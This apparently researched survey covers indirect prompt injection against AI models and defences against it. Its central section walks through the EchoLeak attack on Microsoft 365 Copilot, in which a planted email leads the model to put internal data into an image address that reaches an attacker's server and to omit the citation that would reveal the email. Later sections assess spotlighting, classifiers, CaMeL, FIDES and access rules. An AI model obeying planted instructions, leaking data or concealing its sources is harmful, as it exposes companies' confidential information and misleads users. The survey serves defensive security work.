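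Among the teams that attempted this scenario against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 53 per cent eventually defeated spotlighting and 60 per cent defeated a classifier that looked for injected text, but only 17 per cent defeated all the defences combined. Across all scenarios in the first phase, fewer than 1 per cent of about 371,000 submissions succeeded, though teams faced no penalty for failing and could use what they learned in the next attempt. In a second phase in 2025, no team defeated an improved combination of defences on the same model, but that phase did not include the budget scenario.

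Spotlighting has also been less effective in later tests with fixed attacks. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* used only delimiting. The other two tests in the table used subtler attacks than a demand for a keyword. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) disguised the instructions to match the document's subject, and *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) used text that altered the user's task instead of replacing it.

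 The rates from *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) are for three openly available models.

| Test | Model | Attack success without spotlighting | With spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* | gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| | Qwen3 32B | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* | Haiku | 14.4% | 6.7% |
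| | Llama | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| | Gemini | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 22.1% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 17.5% |
| | Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 8.1% |

The tests used different attacks, so rates can be compared only within each test. Spotlighting roughly halved successful attacks on Haiku and helped noticeably on Llama 3.1, but made little difference for most of the other models.

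### Beliefs at the end of 2024

Most of these later results did not yet exist at the end of 2024. Vendors generally treated access and injection as separate problems, and considered permissions sufficient to control access and filters sufficient to stop injection. Microsoft's documentation discussed them under separate headings, and Slack first answered a report of injection by explaining who could read a public channel. Even RoyChowdhury and colleagues, who had shown how the two problems interact, suggested screening retrieved documents with Microsoft's Prompt Shield classifier, though they warned that it would miss some attacks. They also proposed information-flow control, the kind of tracking Denning had described, but knew of no working version inside a language model.

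The December contest took the same approach. Abdelnabi and colleagues had assembled some of the best defences available, and all of them were meant either to detect planted instructions or to stop the model from following them. If an instruction got past them, no other rule prevented the assistant from emailing the profit forecast to an outsider.

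## January to June 2025: EchoLeak and the naming of the problem

In January 2025, about a month after that contest opened, Aim Labs found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's internal data to an outsider. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, named the attack EchoLeak. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

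The attacker needed no access to the company. Copilot answers only employees, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may search the mailbox when the employee asks a question. If the search returned the attacker's email, the instructions in it entered the context alongside the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. Those instructions led the model to put sensitive information from the context into the address of an image. When the app displayed the answer, it tried to load the image, and the request sent the information to the attacker's server.

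SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Copilot's automated processing was enough to trigger the attack. In Ravia's account, however, the employee still had to ask Copilot a question. The attack was zero-click because the employee could ask about another subject without having seen the email.

The repair took five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said this was very long for such a flaw, and that part of the reason was the time Microsoft needed to involve the right teams and explain the problem to them (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found further security issues in May. Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing.

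Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any customers, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Microsoft was well placed to check because the requests in the final version of the attack would have passed through one of its own services. But Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, and Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack.

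### An email that matches many questions

An attacker who doesn't know what the employee will ask needs an email that Copilot will retrieve for many different questions. Ravia explains how this is possible by assuming that Copilot compares lists of numbers, as Lewis and colleagues' retriever did. A short email has one list d(z), so it scores well only for questions close to its subject. But a search system usually cuts a long email into passages z₁ to zₘ and gives each its own list. If the search returns the k best passages, it will return part of the email whenever

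max(d(z₁) · q(x), …, d(zₘ) · q(x)) > t(x),

where q(x) is the list for the question and t(x) is the score of the k-th best passage from all other documents. Adding a passage on a new subject can raise the left side but never lower it. An attacker can get a similar effect by sending several short emails.

Aim sent one long email with sections on common staff subjects, such as induction and leave, and repeated the same instructions in each section. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various subjects. Ravia does not report how often this worked.

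Aim also tested a less obvious method on an OpenAI program that turns text into such lists. Small random changes to a passage's spelling reduced the cosine similarity between the original and the altered version to as little as 0.7, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. A phrase about greeting cards and another about the philosophy of science scored higher than that. Aim reasoned that a language model would still understand the altered text, so an attacker could spread altered copies of one instruction across many of the subjects a search might cover. Aim did not use this method against Copilot because it didn't know which program Copilot's search used.

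Ana's supplier would need none of this, since she asks about the offer by name.

### The injection classifier

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. Its XPIA classifiers were supposed to catch injected text before it reached Copilot's model. According to *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* (Nakibly, 2025), Copilot ignores planted instructions that the classifiers detect.

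The classifiers missed Aim's email because its instructions appeared to be for the employee. The email never mentioned Copilot or AI. Ravia attributes the failure partly to a shortage of realistic training examples, since planted instructions can be about any subject and in any tone or language. Microsoft trains its Prompt Shields classifier on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it.

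More examples would probably help the classifier only up to a point, because genuine business email contains the same kinds of request. Microsoft could make the classifier stricter, but it would then reject more of that email. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a guide for developers, lists such false positives among the drawbacks of classifiers.

### Links, images and permitted sites

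The next defence limited what an answer could contain if an instruction got through. To prevent leaks like the one in Slack AI, Copilot removed links to external sites from its answers but kept links to internal pages. However, its answers used Markdown, a notation for formatting text that has several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed a less common one.

This gap allowed a leak only if the employee clicked the link. Aim then found that the filter had the same gap for images, which load without a click.

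A third defence was Copilot's content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load content. It was supposed to stop the browser from contacting an unlisted server even if an external image appeared in the answer. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser refused to contact it.

However, the list included many of Microsoft's own services, and some of these would fetch content from any address they received. Aim first found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, in Teams, had no such condition. The browser contacted the Teams service, as the list allowed, and the service passed the request on to the attacker's server. The service was a confused deputy, because the attacker used its place on the list to get the request to a server that was not on it.

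### The missing citation

Copilot also cites its sources, so an employee might have noticed a reference to a strange email. Aim's email asked its recipient not to mention it, giving compliance as the reason, and Copilot left out the citation. RoyChowdhury and colleagues had suppressed a citation in a similar way in 2024. In both cases, the user relied on the model to cite a text that had already influenced the model.

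Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on the published accounts, that an employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image. A correct citation could have led the employee to report the email, but it would not have prevented the leak, because the image loads as the answer appears.

The permission check never failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* quotes Aim's observation that the permission model limits users to their own files, but that these can contain sensitive or proprietary information. Microsoft argues in its documentation that the check helps contain the damage from an injection, since the attacker can reach only what the user can. That limits the damage much more if the victim is a new employee than if it is the finance chief.

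### "LLM scope violation"

Aim used the term "LLM scope violation" for the central step of the attack, in which instructions in untrusted input made the large language model (LLM) attend to trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia considers this a breach of the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system should have only the rights it needs. An email from outside the company has low privilege, so it should not be able to affect what happens to internal data.

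Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights, and the model to a more powerful program that the first one uses. On Unix systems, an administrator can mark a program so that it runs with its owner's rights, whoever starts it. A program with fewer rights may then use the marked one to reach files it could not open itself. This comparison again makes the model a confused deputy.

The comparison explains whose authority the attacker used, but the remedy it suggests is hard to apply to a model. A programmer can limit a marked program to a few kinds of request, whereas a model accepts requests in any wording and receives the employee's and the attacker's in the same text.

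Ravia concedes that EchoLeak fits best under indirect prompt injection, which already headed a well-known list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Ravia still argues for a narrower term, because defenders need to know more exactly what they are defending against, and gives an example from older software. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold. In a stack overflow, that region is on the stack, where the program also keeps the address to return to after finishing a function, so an attacker may be able to overwrite the address and take control. Programmers protect against this with a stack canary, a value placed next to the return address. The program checks the canary before it returns, and stops if the value has changed. Ravia argues that naming the stack overflow separately was extremely important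 for developing this protection.

### A new flaw or a known one

Willison (2025) rejected the new term on the day Aim published it, writing "I don't think this is a new pattern". Willison had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products and traced them all to a language model's inability to distinguish tokens by their source. A few years earlier, Willison had coined "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context, and in that original sense the term already covers EchoLeak.

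Willison is right about the cause. Every scope violation in Aim's sense is an indirect prompt injection, because the definition requires an attacker's instructions in untrusted input. But some indirect prompt injections are not scope violations. For example, instructions in a supplier's email could make an assistant praise the offer in its summary without accessing any internal data. Aim's term therefore distinguishes some injections by what they affect, rather than identifying a separate mistake in the software.

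A scope violation is one kind of prompt injection, just as a stack overflow is one kind of buffer overflow. But the stack is a place in memory where a programmer can put a check, and a language model has no such place. The checks that could work are outside the model, controlling what enters its context and where its answer may go.

"Scope violation" is still useful as a name for an outcome. Microsoft treats indirect prompt injection as a technique and counts it as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as a leak or an unintended action. A scope violation is one such impact. The term also leads investigators to ask which data an email affected. This is a better question than whether the email looks malicious, because it applies even when the email reads like ordinary business.

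In the public record of the flaw, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, Microsoft classified EchoLeak as a form of injection. The record does not use Aim's term, but it does include a rating called "scope", which in the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities indicates whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's authority. Microsoft judged that EchoLeak did and scored it 9.3 out of 10, while NIST judged that it did not and scored it 7.5. The disagreement over scope accounts for 1.1 points of the difference under the scoring formula. The other 0.7 comes from Microsoft's view that the flaw also had a small effect on data integrity.

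Other writers have since used "scope" in conflicting ways. Goldman describes a scope violation as a model being tricked into exposing data beyond what it is "authorized or intended to handle", although Copilot was authorised to read everything that EchoLeak could take. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) uses "scope" for cases where an agent retrieves data the user is not allowed to see. That is a failed permission check, which a company would fix quite differently from a flaw like EchoLeak. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) adopts Aim's term as a class of vulnerability, but the new class adds little in that paper because it is explained by the agent's inability to tell a user's prompt from retrieved text, which is the usual explanation of prompt injection.

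Aim also had a commercial interest in presenting the problem as new, because it sold guardrails, which are programs that check an AI application's inputs and outputs while it runs. Ravia's report says that existing public guardrails don't protect against scope violations and that Aim's own product protects any assistant or agent from them, but it gives no test results for the product. Evidence for the attack doesn't come only from Aim, since Microsoft confirmed the flaw and repaired it.

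### Reddy and Gujral's mitigation table

In September 2025 Reddy and Gujral published a table showing how eight defences would fare against the steps of an attack like EchoLeak. Four of its six columns appear here, with a dash where they considered a defence not applicable.

| Defence in Reddy and Gujral | Scope violation | Automatic loading of an image | Permitted site that forwards requests | Zero-click leak |
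|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging external text in the prompt | Succeeds | – | – | Fails |
| Internal sources only, by default | Succeeds | – | – | Fails |
| Restricting the format of answers | Succeeds | Fails | – | Fails |
| Lists of allowed or blocked addresses | – | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Strict list of sites for the browser | – | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Loading media through a controlled proxy | – | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
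| Human approval | Succeeds | Succeeds | – | Succeeds |
| Monitoring of outgoing data | – | – | – | Fails |

Reddy and Gujral contradict themselves about where these results come from. In the caption, they call the table theoretical and say that it shows which defences "are expected to" work, but in the accompanying text they say that a tick means full coverage "in our tests". In their limitations section, they write that they did not reproduce the attack "or run any experiments". The entries can therefore only be predictions, and it is wrong to cite the table as a test result.

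Some of the predictions also seem to conflict. Reddy and Gujral expect address lists to fail against an automatically loaded image but to succeed against the zero-click leak, which in EchoLeak depended on such an image. Human approval would stop automatic loading only if the user approved the answer before the app displayed it. Microsoft already had a list of sites the browser could load from, and a strict list would have helped only if it excluded the Teams service.

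Reddy and Gujral argue that Copilot should never join external email to a user's internal documents and question, but their advice on tagging is weaker than this principle. As one way to achieve this, they suggest putting tags around the external text and telling the model not to obey anything between them. The external text would still be in the same context as the rest. This tagging is essentially the delimiting that Hines and colleagues advised against in 2024, in a paper that Reddy and Gujral cite for this point.

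The second row of the table is more promising. Reddy and Gujral propose a form of source separation in which an assistant sorts its sources into tiers by how far it trusts them and draws each answer from a single tier. It would use internal sources unless the user explicitly asked for external ones. They write that if Copilot never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, EchoLeak would fail "by design". Their own table seems to contradict this, because it shows the same defence failing against a zero-click leak.

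The text seems more accurate than the table, at least for EchoLeak. Aim's attack relied on Copilot retrieving the email for questions unrelated to its sender. Under the proposed default, Copilot would answer an employee's question about leave from the company's own documents, and the email would never enter the context. The attacker could no longer succeed by covering many subjects in the email and would have to wait for the employee to ask for external content.

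Ana's question names the supplier's offer, so the default doesn't protect her. The result depends on how strictly the assistant applies the rule of one tier per answer. A strict assistant could summarise the offer or the budget but could not compare them. If her request counted as permission to combine the two, she would get the comparison, but the old risk would return for that question. This could still be a reasonable trade-off, since far fewer questions would mix sources and Ana would know when hers did.

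The assistant would also have to classify its sources correctly as internal or external. If a colleague saved the supplier's offer in a shared folder, an assistant that judged documents by location would treat the supplier's text as internal. Reddy and Gujral call for tracking where content came from, but do not specify how an assistant should handle copies.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. It told Goldman that it was adding further layers of defence but did not describe them. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot began to strip embedded images and the less common form of link from incoming external content. They also mention reports of new options to keep Copilot from using external communications in some situations, but give no source for either change.

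In July 2025 Microsoft published an account of its defences against indirect prompt injection, which does not mention EchoLeak. It divides them into measures that prevent an injection, such as system prompts and spotlighting, measures that detect one, such as Prompt Shields, and measures that limit its impact. On limiting impact, Microsoft writes that it doesn't rely on blocking every injection and designs its systems so that a successful one should do no harm. Microsoft compares this approach with protections such as stack canaries, which keep memory errors from becoming usable attacks. Ravia had used the same example to argue for a new term.

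Microsoft describes how it blocked leaks through images after a report from Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher. It says it looks for variants of each reported problem and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Microsoft prefers deterministic measures like these because they can guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

EchoLeak shows how narrow such a guarantee can be. The link filter and the browser's list were fixed rules that did not depend on the model's judgement. The filter removed every link in the notation it recognised, and the browser contacted only sites on its list. Aim succeeded because the filter did not cover another link notation and the list permitted Teams, which forwards requests. Denning's rule would have covered both gaps, but applying it requires identifying the attacker's server as the request's final destination, and the browser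 could identify only Teams.

Outside Microsoft, some people called for a more fundamental change. Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw was using trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'", and that a lasting solution would need either ad hoc controls or a new design that separated the two more clearly. A security executive quoted by SiliconANGLE wanted "inflexible separation" of trusted and untrusted content. Microsoft's own guide advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed, and to use information-flow control to keep untrusted content from influencing important decisions.

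Microsoft's later product changes have mostly concerned detection and the incoming email. Until October 2025, companies' security teams could not see attempted injections in Copilot. Nakibly then announced alerts in Microsoft's security product, Defender, but the only indirect injections they covered were instructions in SharePoint files, so an email like Aim's would not have triggered one.

In July 2026 Microsoft announced a preview of a filter that checks emails for injections before they reach the mailbox. Microsoft classifies a detected message as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the filter is on by default, but only for customers with the more expensive Plan 2 licence, and shared mailboxes, such as one for general enquiries, also need cover because Copilot can read them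 on behalf of any employee with access. The filter still has to recognise an injection, which Microsoft's classifiers failed to do in 2025.

Office 365 for IT Pros also describes a new DLP option that stops Copilot from using external email in its answers. It doesn't depend on recognising an attack, and it applies to messages already in the mailbox. With this option on, Copilot would not have used Aim's email, but it could not have used Ana's offer either. Neither measure put an end to zero-click leaks in Copilot. In December 2026, Aim's former research group, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, reported three new ones (Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*).

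## 2025 and 2026: research designs that keep untrusted text from directing the assistant

Microsoft's classifiers and its new email filter both have to recognise an injection, and even a very good filter will miss some. Suppose that a filter catches each malicious message with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others, and that an attacker sends 100 messages. The chance that at least one gets through is

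1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 per cent. For a filter that catches 95 per cent, it is more than 99 per cent. Willison, who often sees vendors advertise figures like 95 per cent, calls that a failing grade in web security.

Real messages are not independent. A hundred copies of one message will probably all fail or all succeed, but an attacker who rewrites each message that fails can do much better than the formula suggests. Spotlighting was only one of 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested against such attackers, and none held. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most of the original studies had reported rates near zero. (Some of the 12 were meant to stop users from making a model break its rules, rather than to stop injections.)

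An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a program for sending email. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think that an agent free to attempt any task is unlikely to become reliably safe while it depends on current kinds of language model. They propose restricting the agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger a harmful action. An attacker may still fool the model, but the software around the model limits what the agent can then do.

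### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues trace one such arrangement, the dual LLM pattern, to a 2023 proposal by Willison. The pattern uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a variable name, and the privileged model can pass that name to a tool without seeing the output.

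Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL's privileged model turns the request into a plan, written in a restricted form of the programming language Python. If Ana asks for her comparison, the plan might be:

1. Find the supplier's offer in Ana's mailbox.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the prices and delivery dates.
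3. Open the budget.
4. Have the quarantined model compare the extracted values with the budget.
5. Show Ana the comparison.

The privileged model finishes this plan before any tool opens the offer. A program called an interpreter then carries out the steps and makes all the tool calls. If the offer contains an instruction to fetch the competitors' contracts, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for fetching files and the plan has no step for it.

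A fixed plan protects the choice of actions but, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out, not necessarily the data that pass through them. If Ana also asks the assistant to send a list of questions to the contact person named in the offer, the plan would include a step for sending an email. A planted instruction could make the quarantined model supply a different address. The agent would then carry out the steps Ana wanted but send the questions to the wrong person.

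CaMeL tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the proposed call, its values and their tags, and allows or denies the call. If the policy follows Denning's rule for combined data, the interpreter blocks any call that would send the supplier something computed from the budget. The supplier's wording doesn't affect the decision, which depends on the tags.

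*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives this approach a mathematical basis. It defines a small formal language that can express a CaMeL-style agent, and proves that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. In one example, the agent answers an email that contains a planted instruction and still sends the correct message, because the instruction cannot change the subject or body. The theorem only helps if the labels are right, and gives no protection against an outsider's text that someone has labelled trusted.

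Other researchers have extended CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a computer, and *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for describing the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before running it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers agents that work together, where an instruction planted in one agent's database can spread to another.

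### FIDES: hiding text until the agent needs it

A complete plan is hard to write in advance when later steps depend on what a document contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that plans one step at a time. Its planner queries a language model for the next step, carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again.

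In an ordinary agent, the model reads the supplier's offer as soon as a tool returns it, and that text may influence every later step. FIDES gives the conversation and each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a secrecy label that lists who may read it. If a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation's current one, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the conversation remains trusted.

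When Ana asks for her comparison, the model that chooses the steps requests the supplier's email and receives a variable name instead of the text, so it never reads what the supplier wrote. It then opens the budget, which is trusted, and asks a quarantined model to compare the two. The comparison goes into another variable, which is untrusted and readable only by Ana, and FIDES displays it to her.

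Sometimes the planner does need to know what the text says. Ana might ask for a meeting with the supplier if the offer is within the budget. The planner can have the quarantined model answer yes or no, and then read only that answer. An answer chosen from n fixed options carries at most

log₂ n bits

of information, so a yes or no carries one bit, which leaves no room for an instruction. A dishonest offer can still produce the wrong answer. FIDES records the permitted form of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted free text.

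Before each tool call, FIDES can enforce two policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of tool or the values passed to it. The second allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it. The second policy alone does not prevent an injection, but it limits the damage. With only the first policy, the agent could send confidential data to an outsider if trusted data alone led to that decision. Costa and colleagues say one can then assume the disclosure was intentional and treat it as a form of declassification.

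A company can also relax the first policy for particular values. For example, the policy may require a trusted choice of recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in the body. Ana could then ask the assistant to send Ben a summary of the offer, as long as Ben is allowed to read the offer.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks for testing agents against injections in four environments: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. Costa and colleagues used 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals, paired each task with every goal in its environment, and averaged the results over five runs. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools.

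The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful attacks across all environments. Costa and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand and removed those they thought AgentDojo had misjudged.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
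| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks, since the ordinary planner with the checks also allowed none. Hiding text in variables mainly let the agent complete tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. On average across the four environments, the ordinary planner with the checks completed 42 per cent of tasks, and FIDES completed 50 per cent. Travel was the exception, because the policies let many travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text.

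The unprotected planner completed 84 per cent of tasks on the same average, so the protection caused a large drop in completion. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which is easier to accept for their tests with o1, a stronger OpenAI model. FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks with o1, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o. The researchers also report that FIDES with o1 performed only 6.3 per cent worse than the ordinary planner, but they measured this with the policy checks turned off. Without the checks, FIDES provides no guarantees, and 21 attacks succeeded against it with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with variables.

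The workspace results are the closest to Ana's case, and they show a smaller loss, from 75 to 59 per cent. The agent could choose its steps without knowing the documents' contents in 95 per cent of the workspace tasks, but in only 56 per cent of the banking tasks. Many of the remaining banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are designed to prevent.

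The zeros in the last column depend on the labelling by Costa and colleagues, who marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't know which fields an attacker will use, so it would have to mark everything an outsider could have written, including copies that employees have saved. But an attacker who keeps rewriting a message gains much less against the policy checks than against a filter, because the checks don't depend on the wording.

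*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (repeating the user's request after the outside text) and tool filtering (removing tools the task does not need), with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. According to the paper, this drop should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

Both systems also take more time and computation. *ToolFence* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo with the same model in both roles and found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt. CaMeL's model has to write a program, which is usually longer than a simple choice of tool. In FIDES, each question to the quarantined model adds another turn. Costa and colleagues did not optimise this, but suggest combining questions and running tool calls in parallel.

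Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) object in *A2AS* that CaMeL also requires developers to restructure their applications, which may be impractical. Their competing framework avoids this by putting tags around outside text and adding security instructions to the context. It also limits which tools an agent may use, but the tags and instructions, like spotlighting, work only if the model follows them.

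### What the guarantees exclude

Costa and colleagues prove that their policy checks can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of a company's data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the effect of a particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that

public(g(d₁)) = public(g(d₂)),

where public(·) is the part of the data that an outsider can see. For any given sequence of calls, the outsider therefore sees the same result whatever the secrets are.

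The choice of sequence can still reveal something, as in Denning's implicit flows. For instance, an invitation to a meeting could show the supplier that the offer was within the budget. The definition also does not cover what an outsider could learn from timing or the size of network messages. A stronger property, noninterference, would also cover the choice of sequence. But Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because once an agent had used a tool that might read secrets, it could use almost no tool with publicly visible effects.

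Neither system ensures that the answer is reliable. In FIDES, a planted instruction can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and it could also make the model misstate a delivery date. Costa and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it affected the agent's actions or broke confidentiality, not if it changed only the text. Ana could therefore receive a false comparison from a system that had stopped every attack in the table.

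Both systems also trust the user's request. If Ana copied a paragraph of the offer into her question, the systems would treat any instruction in it as hers.

An assistant's reply can also leak company data, as EchoLeak did through an image in a reply. FIDES checks its policies only before tool calls, because Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless. They note that the planner could check its replies too. An assistant that displays images from other servers would need that check.

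### Simpler patterns for document questions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for restricting agents, and each pattern rules out some tasks. The strictest is the action selector, in which the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. It suits a customer service bot that directs people to the right settings page, but not an assistant that summarises documents, because the model would never see their contents.

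Map-reduce is more useful for questions about many documents. A separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as a number. Suppose Ana has offers from 12 suppliers and wants to know which are within the budget. Each copy reads one offer and returns a price, and an ordinary program checks that the price is a number and compares it with the budget. A dishonest supplier can misstate its own price but can't affect the other 11 results. No model sees both an offer and the budget. The pattern doesn't help much when Ana wants to compare the wording of two contracts, because a restricted answer can't include the wording.

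Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three options for an assistant that handles email and a calendar: a fixed plan, the dual LLM pattern, and asking the user to confirm each important action. They expect a fixed plan to reduce usefulness only slightly, because the right sequence of actions rarely depends on what an outsider wrote. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. With a fixed plan, an instruction planted in a calendar entry can change the text of the message but cannot add a recipient.

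None of the three designs fully solves the problem of replying to an attacker. If the user asks for a reply to the attacker's email, sending one is part of the plan. The planted instruction could make the model search for additional information and hide it in the reply, for instance in invisible characters. The user would see nothing wrong with the draft and approve it.

### Sources that every participant may read

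Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) propose a rule for this case in *Position*. In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting, and the email contains a hidden instruction to reveal a project's revenue. Alice's assistant finds that the revenue is 7 million dollars and encodes the figure in a draft reply proposing 7 May. Alice would see only a date, and a filter that looks for financial data would not catch it.

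They argue that this attack would also work against CaMeL, because an attacker can get around its policies by disguising the data. This seems too strong, because CaMeL attaches its tags to a value regardless of its text. A strict policy should therefore block sending Bob a draft that the model wrote after reading the revenue file. The criticism applies better to a policy that examines the text, or to one that relies on Alice to approve the exception after seeing only the draft.

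Under the proposed rule, an assistant may use a retrieved document only if every participant in the interaction may read it:

participants ⊆ readers(document).

If Ana asks for a reply to the supplier, the participants are Ana and the supplier. The supplier is not allowed to read the budget, so the assistant either leaves it out of the context or asks Ana for permission to use it. An assistant that sends messages without review must leave it out. Asking Ana about the source is better than asking her about the draft, because she would immediately wonder why a message to the supplier needs the budget, whereas the draft might contain only a harmless date.

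Denning's rule applies when data leave, which requires tracking everything that influenced the data. Bhatt and colleagues apply their rule before the document reaches the model, so no tracking is needed. This rules out some legitimate uses. For example, the assistant could not check the budget to decide how firmly to word a reply, even if the reply revealed nothing about the budget.

The rule also requires the assistant to know who the participants are. Bhatt and colleagues define a participant as any user involved in the interaction, which leaves it unclear whether the supplier is one. If Ana is the only participant when she asks for a comparison that only she will read, the assistant may use both the offer and the budget. An image in the answer could still send data to a server whose owner was not listed as a participant. Counting the author of every retrieved message as a participant would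 prevent this, but then Ana would not get her comparison.

The rule for retrieved documents is only a proposal, but Microsoft uses a related rule in Copilot Tuning, which lets large companies train a model further on their own documents. Because the model may reveal what it learned, even in paraphrase, only people with permission to read every training document can use it.

This makes the choice of documents a trade-off. A model trained on more files knows more about the company, but fewer people may use it. If an administrator names the users, the system selects the documents that all of them may read. Otherwise it looks for a set of documents D and a set of users U such that every user in U may read every document in D, and tries to make

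|D| × |U|

as large as possible. For example, if 40 people may read 500 documents and five of them may read another 200, the first group gives 500 × 40 = 20,000 and the second gives 700 × 5 = 3,500. The system would train on the 500 documents and give the model to all 40 people.

Finding the best combination is computationally very hard in a large company. Bhatt and colleagues therefore take each existing access list, find all the documents that everyone on it may read, and add anyone else who may read them all. They then keep the combination with the largest product. This should work reasonably well, because companies tend to use the same few access lists for many files. They have not yet addressed access that changes after training, such as when someone loses the right to read one of the 500 documents.

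### Access decided by a model

Bhatt and colleagues want a fixed rule because a defense that works only some of the time gives an attacker a chance. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) see a drawback in fixed rules because somebody has to classify every document and keep the classifications up to date. In ARBITER, an administrator describes each role in ordinary language, and a language model decides whether a question suits the user's role. The same model later checks whether that user may see the answer.

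They tested it on 603 descriptions of spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, because companies do not share their confidential files and no suitable benchmark existed. Each description was marked with the types of character that can cast the spell. Of 389 questions, the system should have answered 128 and blocked 261. The best of four models made the right decision 85 per cent of the time. A conventional filter that compared the user's role with the document's marks did so 91 per cent of the time.

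The gap is wider for the more dangerous mistake, answering a forbidden question. Lorenzo and colleagues report that ARBITER blocked 91 per cent of the 261 forbidden questions and the conventional filter blocked 98 per cent, so ARBITER let through about 23 and the filter about five. Some of the filter's failures occurred because the spells were in the model's training data and it answered without the documents. A company's private budget is much less likely to be in that data, so the filter would probably do better in a company than in this test.

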